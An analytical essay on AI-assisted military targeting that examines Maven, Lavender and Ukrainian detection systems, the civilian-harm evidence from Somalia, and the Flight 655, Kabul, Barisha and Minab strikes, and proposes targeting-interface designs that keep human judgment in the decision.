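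Software also got warnings to aircrews sooner. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to send intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Warning a crew about an active missile battery does not require anyone to decide whom to attack, so there is little reason to keep people in that step.

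The official record contains much less information about accuracy. Cooper told the Senate in May that he knew of only one incident of civilian casualties in more than 13,600 strikes, the attack on a school in Minab, according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald. The newspaper had earlier found damage to 22 schools and 17 medical facilities. Cooper replied that Central Command had no corroboration. Damage to a school does not prove that anyone was hurt or that the attack was unlawful, since the bomb may have hit a military target next door. But Cooper was counting only incidents his command knew about, and it would know of few if it investigated little.

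### Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army used a program called Gospel to propose buildings to attack in Gaza, and another called Lavender to mark people as likely members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most of the public detail about these programs comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists.

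Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the fighting of May 2021 a machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. His comparison may mix finished targets with proposals that an officer has yet to check, which are easier to produce.

Yuval Abraham's article *Lavender* (2024), in +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with six officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred and judged about 90 percent of the marks correct. After that, officers could act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

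Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. If 10 percent of the whole list was wrong, 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Checking that each person was a man would remove the women, because the armed groups' fighters were men, but it would not catch a man whom the software had confused with someone else. If a fifth of the people wrongly listed were women, the check would remove 740 of them and leave 2,960.

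The 90 percent figure measures precision, and it depends on whom the staff counted as a member. One source told Abraham that engineers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used a similarly broad definition, they could have counted Lavender as correct when it marked someone whom the law protected from attack.

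Two officers also said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this limit was a judgment made in advance and then applied to thousands of cases. Commanders set the limit, so even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have prevented those civilian deaths.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. It said that analysts examined each target independently and that commanders assessed civilian harm for each strike. This is partly compatible with the officers' account, since looking at a name for 20 seconds is, in a sense, examining it. The officers were describing their own work and their accounts broadly agreed, so they are hard to dismiss. But outsiders cannot confirm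 the review times or the error rate without the sample and the approval logs.

### Ukraine: video, camouflage and decoys

Ukraine's Delta system mainly combines data, putting reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared map. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that another program, Avengers, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in footage from drones and cameras. A tank filmed on two different days might be counted twice, so this figure also measures volume. Ukrainian commanders and drone crews still chose what to attack.

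The amount of footage explains why Ukraine wanted such software. OCHI, a non-profit system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours since 2022. Watching all of it once would take a thousand analysts a year, at 2,000 hours each. Developers can also use the footage to train new detectors, an advantage that an army at peace lacks.

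Russia laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it. An analyst would probably recognise it at a glance. Engineers can add pictures of tyre-covered planes to the training data, but until they do, the same trick may work against every copy of the model. This weakness and Maven's low scores in snow are good reasons to keep analysts who can still search by eye.

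Concealment and deception work on people too. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had apparently mistaken the copies for real launchers.

Getting from detection to a lawful target is also easier in Ukraine than in most places. Few civilian objects near the front look like tanks, so software that finds a tank has already done much of the work of identifying it as a military target. Success there is weak evidence that software can identify lawful targets in a yard of trucks at the edge of a town, where the trucks could be civilian.

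### Somalia before and after Maven

The only published comparison of civilian harm before and after an army received targeting software covers Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compares the periods before and after December 2017, when Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

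| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths came from a higher average toll per strike, which two or three especially deadly attacks could explain.

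The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means nine strikes out of 64 and "more than 1 in 5" means 32 out of 153, a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

A change in the rules is another possible explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a requirement that the military be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Donald Bolduc, the general who then commanded special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically", and that the military carried out strikes it would previously have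 rejected. The Intercept reported that US Africa Command disputed his description of its standards but would not give its own.

Commanders also no longer needed high-level approval for each strike. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command, said this let them attack targets "in a more rapid fashion", according to Garowe Online's *Somalia*. The faster pace he described came from removing a human check and required no software.

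The timing of the increase fits the rule change better than it fits Maven. The United States carried out 14 strikes in 2016 and, by the count Garowe Online cites, 38 in 2017, when Maven was present for at most the last month. There were 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Strikes were therefore rising steeply before the software was in use. The comparison also uses December 2017 as its dividing line, which puts nine months under the looser rules into the "before" period, so it does not cleanly separate the effects of the two changes.

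Troops may not have used Maven much in the later period. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the algorithms assisted, and special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first. Any strike carried out while it was disconnected would still count toward the later period.

### Counting the dead

The comparison also depends on how accurately Airwars could count civilian deaths. By February 2020 Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia. Airwars, drawing on local reports, photographs and military documents, put the number since 2007 at between 71 and 139. Africa Command's figure is hard to trust. Its staff had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya without interviewing any civilian witnesses, according to researchers cited by The Intercept. A document obtained by The Intercept (2019) suggested that the command might be counting all men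 of military age as combatants.

Airwars could also have overcounted. Several countries carry out air strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that trackers with broad criteria for inclusion may attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. If such mistakes were equally common before and after December 2017, they would not much affect the comparison of rates. But journalists may have watched Somalia more closely as the bombing increased, which would have uncovered a larger share of the deaths.

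Later comparisons may be even harder. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

Shabibi acknowledges the rule change, the delegation of approvals and the greater use of contractors, and he does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the deaths. His conclusion is that there is no evidence it reduced harm, and the figures bear that out. They would look the same, however, if the software had helped. Suppose the looser rules raised deaths per strike by 65 percent and Maven then cut them by 20 percent. The combined effect would be:

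0.39 × 1.65 × 0.80 = 0.51

That is almost exactly the later rate. With other invented numbers, Maven could equally have made matters worse. But the figures are evidence against any claim that early Maven made American strikes in Somalia so much more precise that civilians were safer overall.

### The case that software improves precision

The military argues that people and software can catch each other's mistakes. Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone. He said he wanted software to process the data and people to supply context and "legal intent". Palantir now emphasises civilian protection when presenting its products, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reported that the company has demonstrated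 a tool that combines several sources to show whether civilians are in or beside a proposed target.

Such a tool could plausibly save lives. An officer who sees that children were dropped off at a school last week, next to an old record listing the site as a barracks, is more likely to stop the attack. The Army's 2021 test also suggests that people and software can do better together, though it covered only detecting objects.

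David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that planners in 2015 could need more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, because some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He expects software to shorten such delays. It can do so safely if it helps planners reach that certainty sooner. But a commander can also shorten delays by requiring less certainty, as the United States did in Somalia, and a reader could not tell from approval times alone which had happened.

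Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, is less optimistic about current tools. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which only copies existing tasks can "speed up that type of error". He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. An essay in Lawfare similarly blames the Pentagon's target-selection process more than its use of AI.

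Very little public evidence links software to a particular strike. In February 2024 Moore said that Maven had helped to identify targets for American strikes in the Middle East, including in Iraq. Up to three civilians reportedly died in the strikes in Iraq, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one of the deaths, according to Airwars. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. One case is not enough to calculate an error rate. Airwars also reported that the US military said it has no way of knowing whether particular strikes used AI. If so, the Pentagon cannot test its claim that AI improves precision.

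To test AI-assisted targeting, the Pentagon would need to record for every proposed target what the software contributed, which version it was, what staff changed, how long they took and whether they approved the attack. Investigators would then need to establish what each strike hit and whom it hurt, preferably without knowing whether software was involved. A simple comparison of strikes with and without software could still mislead, because staff might use the software mostly for hurried or difficult cases. The Pentagon could reduce that problem by giving a new tool to some randomly chosen units a few months before others and keeping the rules of engagement the same.

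A study comparing strikes with and without the software would also need many strikes. Suppose 10 percent of strikes harm civilians without the software and 8 percent with it. Researchers would need about 3,200 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold. Somalia had 217 strikes across both periods. The war in Iran had more than enough, but the necessary records are missing.

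### Why target counts measure speed

Suppose a targeting cell approves 100 targets a day and two of them are mistakes. With new software, it approves 1,000 a day and its error rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. The cell now makes ten mistaken attacks a day instead of two, even though each decision is half as likely to be wrong. If the error rate had instead risen to 10 percent, there would be 100 mistaken attacks a day, but the army would still report 1,000 targets.

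The number of mistaken attacks is the number of targets attacked times the error rate, so an army that attacks ten times as many targets must cut its error rate by 90% to keep the number of mistakes from growing. It may have good military reasons to accept some growth, because a faster campaign might end the war sooner. But that decision requires weighing benefits against harms, and nobody can tell from the number of mistakes whether it was made well.

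A count also gives equal weight to targets of very different value. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run through his list of targets in Iran. Yet in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. The 13,000 strikes did not by themselves achieve what the planners wanted, though striking fewer targets might not have worked better.

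Records of rejected targets would be more informative. If staff turned down 150 of 1,000 proposals because the records were old or civilians were nearby, the review was clearly changing decisions. A cell that rejected none might have excellent software, or its staff might be approving proposals without properly checking them. Investigators could find out which by re-examining a random sample of the approved proposals and any rejected ones, with more time than the original staff had.

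## Four attacks examined: Flight 655, Kabul, Barisha and Minab

Militaries sometimes re-examine targets they approved, usually after civilians have died and reporters have started asking questions. Four attacks between 1988 and February 2026 left enough evidence to separate, at least partly, what people or sensors detected, what someone inferred from it, what anyone checked and who decided to fire. AI reportedly played some part in only two of them.

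Four failures cannot show whether AI makes such attacks more or less common. The public heard about these cases because people died, while an attack that an analyst or a program prevented often leaves no record. Nobody knows how many similar decisions turned out well, so we cannot calculate a failure rate. The cases are more useful for testing remedies. If better cameras would not have saved anyone in a particular attack, buying them does not fix the problem that caused it.

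### Flight 655: a climbing airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the system's tapes, which had recorded an airliner in its assigned corridor, climbing steadily past 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian code.

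But the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. Iran's air force shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas with the airlines, and the crew knew that F-14s had moved there. One operator had also picked up a military code. It probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still reading signals from the airfield after the airliner had left. Once the crew believed they were tracking a fighter, some reported a descent that Aegis never recorded. Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data".

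People did make checks. A petty officer looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it; the plane had left 27 minutes late. Another officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The crew radioed warnings and got no reply. Rogers told an admiral that he intended to fire. The admiral, relying on the same mistaken reports, agreed, and Rogers gave the order.

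Nobody seems to have compared the recorded altitude with the reported one and chosen the wrong one, although writers sometimes describe what happened as a crew overruling a correct machine. The large screens showed each aircraft's position and course but not its altitude, so a crew member had to read successive altitudes from a small display and work out whether they were rising. Better radar would therefore have changed nothing, but an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have saved the flight.

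More time would probably have helped too. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after he first noticed the aircraft as a possible threat, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout. A few minutes later the airliner would have been higher and past the ship. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been attacking. The year before, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark. If Rogers thought that failing to stop an attacker was nine times as bad as shooting down an innocent plane, he should have fired at any probability of attack above 10 percent.

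The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged Flight 655 to be no threat. He was under less pressure because the aircraft seemed to be approaching another ship. Still, his assessment is evidence that an officer could read the situation correctly with the equipment of the time.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence reports suggested that another attack was coming and might involve a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

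Drone crews and analysts followed one such car for about eight hours. They watched the driver stop at a building they linked to the Islamic State group, pick up a bag, and load containers with other men, and they inferred that he was preparing a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American food charity. The bag held a laptop and the containers held water. The analysts mostly identified the objects and movements correctly but misjudged what they meant, and an object detector would have had no better way to know their meaning.

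The commander of the strike cell decided he had reasonable certainty and approved the attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

Confirmation bias can make long surveillance worse than short surveillance. Suppose that at first there is a 1 percent chance that the driver is a bomber, and that the analysts then see a series of innocent acts, each just as likely from a charity worker as from a bomber. The probability should stay at 1 percent. If the analysts instead treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber, the odds double every time:

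| Acts seen | Odds that he is a bomber | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

Ten ordinary errands have turned a weak suspicion into near certainty. The numbers are invented, and the real analysts had other intelligence to consider, but another eight hours of watching would not have helped people who interpreted the driver's acts this way. Assigning someone to argue that the driver was innocent might have helped, and so might finding out who owned the car.

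Better perception might still have saved lives. Said reported that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although a viewer had to be looking for the child to notice. Software that marked every person in the courtyard could have alerted the crew in time to call off the shot, but it is less clear that they would have done so. A commander might have accepted the child's death as proportionate because he wrongly believed that the car held a bomb meant for a crowded airport.

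### Barisha: a vehicle that people had missed

In October 2019 American special forces raided a compound in the Syrian village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed as it drove through the village. The ground commander ordered an attack on the vehicle.

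Helicopters hit the vehicle about 300 metres from the compound. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their companion, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers and that his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released its results.

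Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the analysts had not found on their own, but the detection did not show who was inside. Someone had to infer that the occupants were hostile. The public accounts do not establish what evidence the commander had for this, what he checked, or whether he knew that software had found the vehicle.

If Barakat's account is true, better detection by Maven contributed to the deaths of two civilians, because the commander could not have ordered an attack on a vehicle that nobody had noticed. If the vehicle was carrying enemy fighters, the same output from Maven may have protected the American troops.

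The commander had to protect people on the ground and probably had very little time to decide. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 30 seconds. Watching it for longer might have revealed tired workers with coffee and pumpkin seeds, as Barakat described them, or it might have let an attacker reach the compound. Faster detection could give a commander more time in such a case, which would help if the troops used that time to find out who was in the vehicle.

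The disagreement about the occupants also affects any count of the software's mistakes. An analyst using the military's verdict would record no civilian harm at Barisha, while one using Barakat's would record two deaths and a serious injury.

### Minab: a school on an old target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

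The change of use was visible in satellite images. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the grounds had a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The school also had a website with photographs of pupils and appeared in a local business listing, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Airwars (2026).

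A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, reported that at least one American analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, saying that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

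The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on typed entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A source quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said the responsible office in this case was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command. Another source told the newspaper that the building was on the target list as a factory.

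People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA had passed on the building with a military label, and that officers at Central Command had used the old data to create the coordinates. On this account, the site was treated as military simply because the record labeled it that way. The missile seems to have gone where its planners sent it, so a more accurate weapon would not have prevented the error.

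### The checks that could have caught it

Several routine checks might have stopped the attack. When the DIA's information is old, officers are supposed to compare it with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They are also supposed to check targets against the no-strike lists. Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it before the first day of a campaign. No one has publicly confirmed that the vetting took place.

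Another round of human review normally comes 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Without such a comparison, a reviewer with an outdated file would have had little reason to doubt it, because she would have had nothing else to check it against.

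The most serious allegation is that commanders had reason to doubt the intelligence. CNN's sources said that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were inside the platform staff used to develop targets.

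Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the school as a target. A three-star commander usually gives such approval. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since American procedures require a human to decide, but that doesn't show whether the approver judged the evidence carefully or merely accepted a file that others had prepared.

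### Rival explanations

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human mistake probably had. The newspaper cited a precedent from 1999, when the CIA gave the military wrong targeting data based on outdated maps and an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. The Belgrade strike is good evidence that a target list can go wrong in this way without AI, but it cannot establish what happened 27 years later, when planners had different software.

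Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it could have compared the images or found the school on the internet. Either check probably would have found the school. But The New Arab reports that a surveillance tool had already picked up the changes and that the finding never reached the database. Another program's finding could have been lost in the same way. Albergotti wrote in March that the suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong", but later reports have made that conclusion look premature.

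One of them came from Bloomberg, which reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and named staff cuts and over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Washington Post had earlier written that the Maven Smart System suggested targets for the campaign and issued their coordinates. The Post's account is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's statement that the military mainly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. It could be consistent with The New York Times' account that officers created the coordinates, if they used Maven to do so.

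However, a recommendation from Maven could mean several things. A detector might have marked the building as military from a new image. The platform might have ranked an old database entry highly because the building was close to other naval buildings. Or it might have displayed the entry in a list. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not been on a list already. If so, the software may only have repeated a human mistake, but it could still have made that mistake more dangerous by displaying an old record near the top of a screen.

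Staff cuts may have contributed to the deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a 90 percent cut to the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and helped compile no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former member of the Pentagon office responsible, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists. But he also said that staff knew the list was out of date while he was there, so the problem did not begin with the cuts. Current and former staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths.

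| Explanation | Who supports it | Main evidence | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human failure | Officials quoted by The New York Times; Albergotti | Staff missed the change or failed to record it | Whether software made the failure more likely |
| Old data in separate systems | Sources cited by The Decoder and Associated Press | The 2019 note never reached the target database | Why later reviews did not correct the entry |
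| Speed | CNN's sources, in Cohen | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings for expediency | Whether the school's own entry carried a warning |
| The software's recommendation | Bloomberg, cited by EconoTimes | Maven reportedly recommended the site | Whether this changed anyone's decision |
| Staff cuts | Bloomberg; a former official quoted by Associated Press | Fewer people checked targets and updated no-strike lists | Whether they would have found this school |

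These explanations are compatible. Old data made the mistake possible, and hurried approval could have let it through. Smaller staffs would have had less time to notice it, and a high ranking from the software could have made them less inclined to check. "Human failure" is too broad to be a separate explanation, because people designed the databases, cut the staff, bought the software and set the pace.

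Old data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. It appears in the preliminary inquiry and in several newspapers' reporting, and anyone can check it against the satellite images. The claim about speed depends on anonymous sources, but it is specific and consistent with other accounts. Three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. The evidence that Maven's recommendation caused the strike is weaker. To assess that claim, investigators would need platform logs showing where the entry came from, how highly the software ranked it, whether the approver saw a warning and how long each person spent on the file.

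Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, does not blame the software alone. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The military had therefore lost some of the expertise it needed to supervise the software before the software became widespread.

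### Unpublished findings and different death tolls

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, two stages of a routine damage assessment had indicated that American forces were responsible. An officer from outside Central Command then led an inquiry and submitted a report in April. According to a US official, Central Command kept the report for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system.

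The DIA would normally also have carried out a third stage, reviewing all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented after such a prominent strike. The official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. That would be reasonable if the inquiry were public, but neither review is currently available to outsiders.

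In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until at least 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and explained its actions in less than a month.

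The physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the attack, though President Trump has said he does not think it did. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike but did not formally accept responsibility. He also said the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base. Even if the base was active, a school next to it would still be a civilian building unless the enemy was using it for military action.

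The death tolls differ partly because the explosions made many victims hard to identify. An Iranian official said about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, and families later needed DNA tests.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | at least 175 |
| Later Iranian official toll | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a six-month foetus |
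| Airwars | 157 to 168, of whom at least 123 were children |

The prosecutor presented his figure as a correction to the official 168 after detailed investigation. Airwars includes a death in its minimum only if it can confirm it through independent sources, so it left out two children the prosecutor had named but included people he had not. A UN mission also counted 157 deaths, EconoTimes reports. Some news articles say 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of 182, probably because they mistook the old total for the number of pupils killed. These differences do not affect the explanation of the strike, but they would affect calculations of civilian deaths per strike.

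Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Survivors described two explosions at the school, Iran's education ministry reported three strikes, and a legal analysis in Just Security counted three missiles hitting the compound. Investigators with the mission plan could settle this quickly, and could also establish whether planners had chosen the school building itself or a larger group of buildings that included it.

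### What would have saved the school

The commander at Barisha was looking at a moving vehicle, whereas the planners of the Minab strike were targeting a building that had stood in the same place for years, with a playground visible in ordinary satellite images. Any analyst who had compared a recent image with an old one would probably have questioned the building's entry on the target list, and software could have done the same for every entry. Better perception would therefore have helped in February, but only if the result, unlike the 2019 note, had reached someone who could remove the target.

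Attacking the base at night could have reduced the deaths even if the record had not been corrected. The missiles struck in the late morning, when the building was full, and the classrooms would have been empty at night. The planners may have had good military reasons to strike in the first hours of the war, and they apparently did not know that children were there. But attackers are already expected under the law to consider timing, and a night attack would have given some protection against a mistake the planners did not know they had made.

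More time would have helped at Minab, though it did not at Kabul, because there was a specific question and evidence that could answer it. Suppose that 200 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and that 1 percent of those sites had since passed to civilians. Ignoring the warnings would lead to about two attacks on civilian sites. If an analyst needed half an hour to check each site against a new image and public maps, checking all 200 would take 100 hours, or one working day for 13 analysts.

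The real numbers are secret, and some sites would take much longer to check. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But if CNN's sources are right, the existing software had already warned the commanders that they did not know enough. In deciding whether to wait for an answer, the commanders had to judge how much danger to civilians they would accept to act faster.

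## How targeting tools can be designed around the division

If CNN's sources are right about the warnings on Iranian targets, the software allowed commanders to bypass them. A designer could have required someone to check the evidence before anyone could bypass a warning. Designers also choose what a screen shows and in what order, which affects whether people make the judgments assigned to them or merely confirm the machine's. Few armies, if any, have published tests of such designs in a working targeting cell. The evidence for them comes mostly from laboratory experiments, civilian trials and investigations of mistakes.

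### Marking a place to look

A detector can show an analyst where to look and leave the conclusion to her. It might label a box "12 vehicles" instead of "enemy supply unit". She would still get most of the time savings, which come from not searching empty ground. In the Army's 2021 test and the Swedish breast-screening trial, software helped mainly by directing experts' attention.

The plainer label should also reduce automation bias, because the analyst can check it by eye. None of the experiments on machine advice compared a neutral label with one that names a target, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

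Hiding too much of the detector's output would slow the analyst down. If the detector can tell a rocket launcher from a fuel lorry, she needs that information to decide which detections to examine first. A sensible compromise is to show the type of object, which can be identified from the image, and leave out whether it is hostile.

A detector's marks on an image can't help an analyst find what the detector missed. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, recommends that analysts spot-check imagery without the marks and add the missed objects to the training data. Where targets are rare, most of these checks will find nothing, so analysts could start where other intelligence suggests the enemy is hiding.

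### Two screens for two questions

Identifying an object and deciding whether it may be attacked require different evidence, but one display often covers both. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of software for an artillery officer that reports likely threats, ranks them and suggests which units could attack them. Such software has already matched a truck with a gun by the time the officer considers whose truck it is.

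A designer could split a targeting tool into two screens. On the first, an analyst would see the images and other intelligence and record what the object is and what it is used for, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. This screen would not show weapons or priority. The second would open only after someone had signed the identification. It would show the evidence that the object is currently military, who is nearby, the expected harm and what the attack would achieve. If the analyst wrote "forty trucks, owner unknown", the second screen would stay closed until somebody found evidence of the owner.

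The Kabul strike is the best argument for this design. The analysts correctly saw men loading containers but wrongly inferred that there was a bomb. A separate screen would have made them write down that inference and the evidence for it, so a lawyer could have seen how little evidence they had, even though the screen would not have shown that the containers held water.

The change should be easy to program, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe platforms on which users arrange their own steps, in parallel or in sequence. It would add some time to the work on every target. It could also remove useful context if designers hid too much. A building's position beside a naval base is evidence about its use, so the first screen should show the map and omit only the plan of attack.

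### Dates, and a block on old records

A target's record can have a recent review date but rely on old evidence. Senator Kaine's office objected in a letter to the defence secretary that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after an analyst questioned its status in 2019. The imagery behind the strike on the school was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, and some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

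The screen should therefore show when someone last observed each fact and when someone last approved the file. To do this, the software must track where each fact came from. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, a design for Brazil's armed forces, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose scoring such software partly on how many of its recommendations come with a complete chain of evidence.

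How old is too old depends on how quickly things change. If a share r of some type of site changes use each year, the chance that a site has changed in the t years since anyone looked is:

1 − e^(−rt)

At an invented rate of 1 percent a year, the chance that an image is out of date after seven years is 6.8 percent. A commander who would accept only a 0.1 percent chance needs an image from the past 37 days. For a parked truck, the limit on an image's age might be minutes. Choosing these limits is a judgment made in advance, so a commander should sign them.

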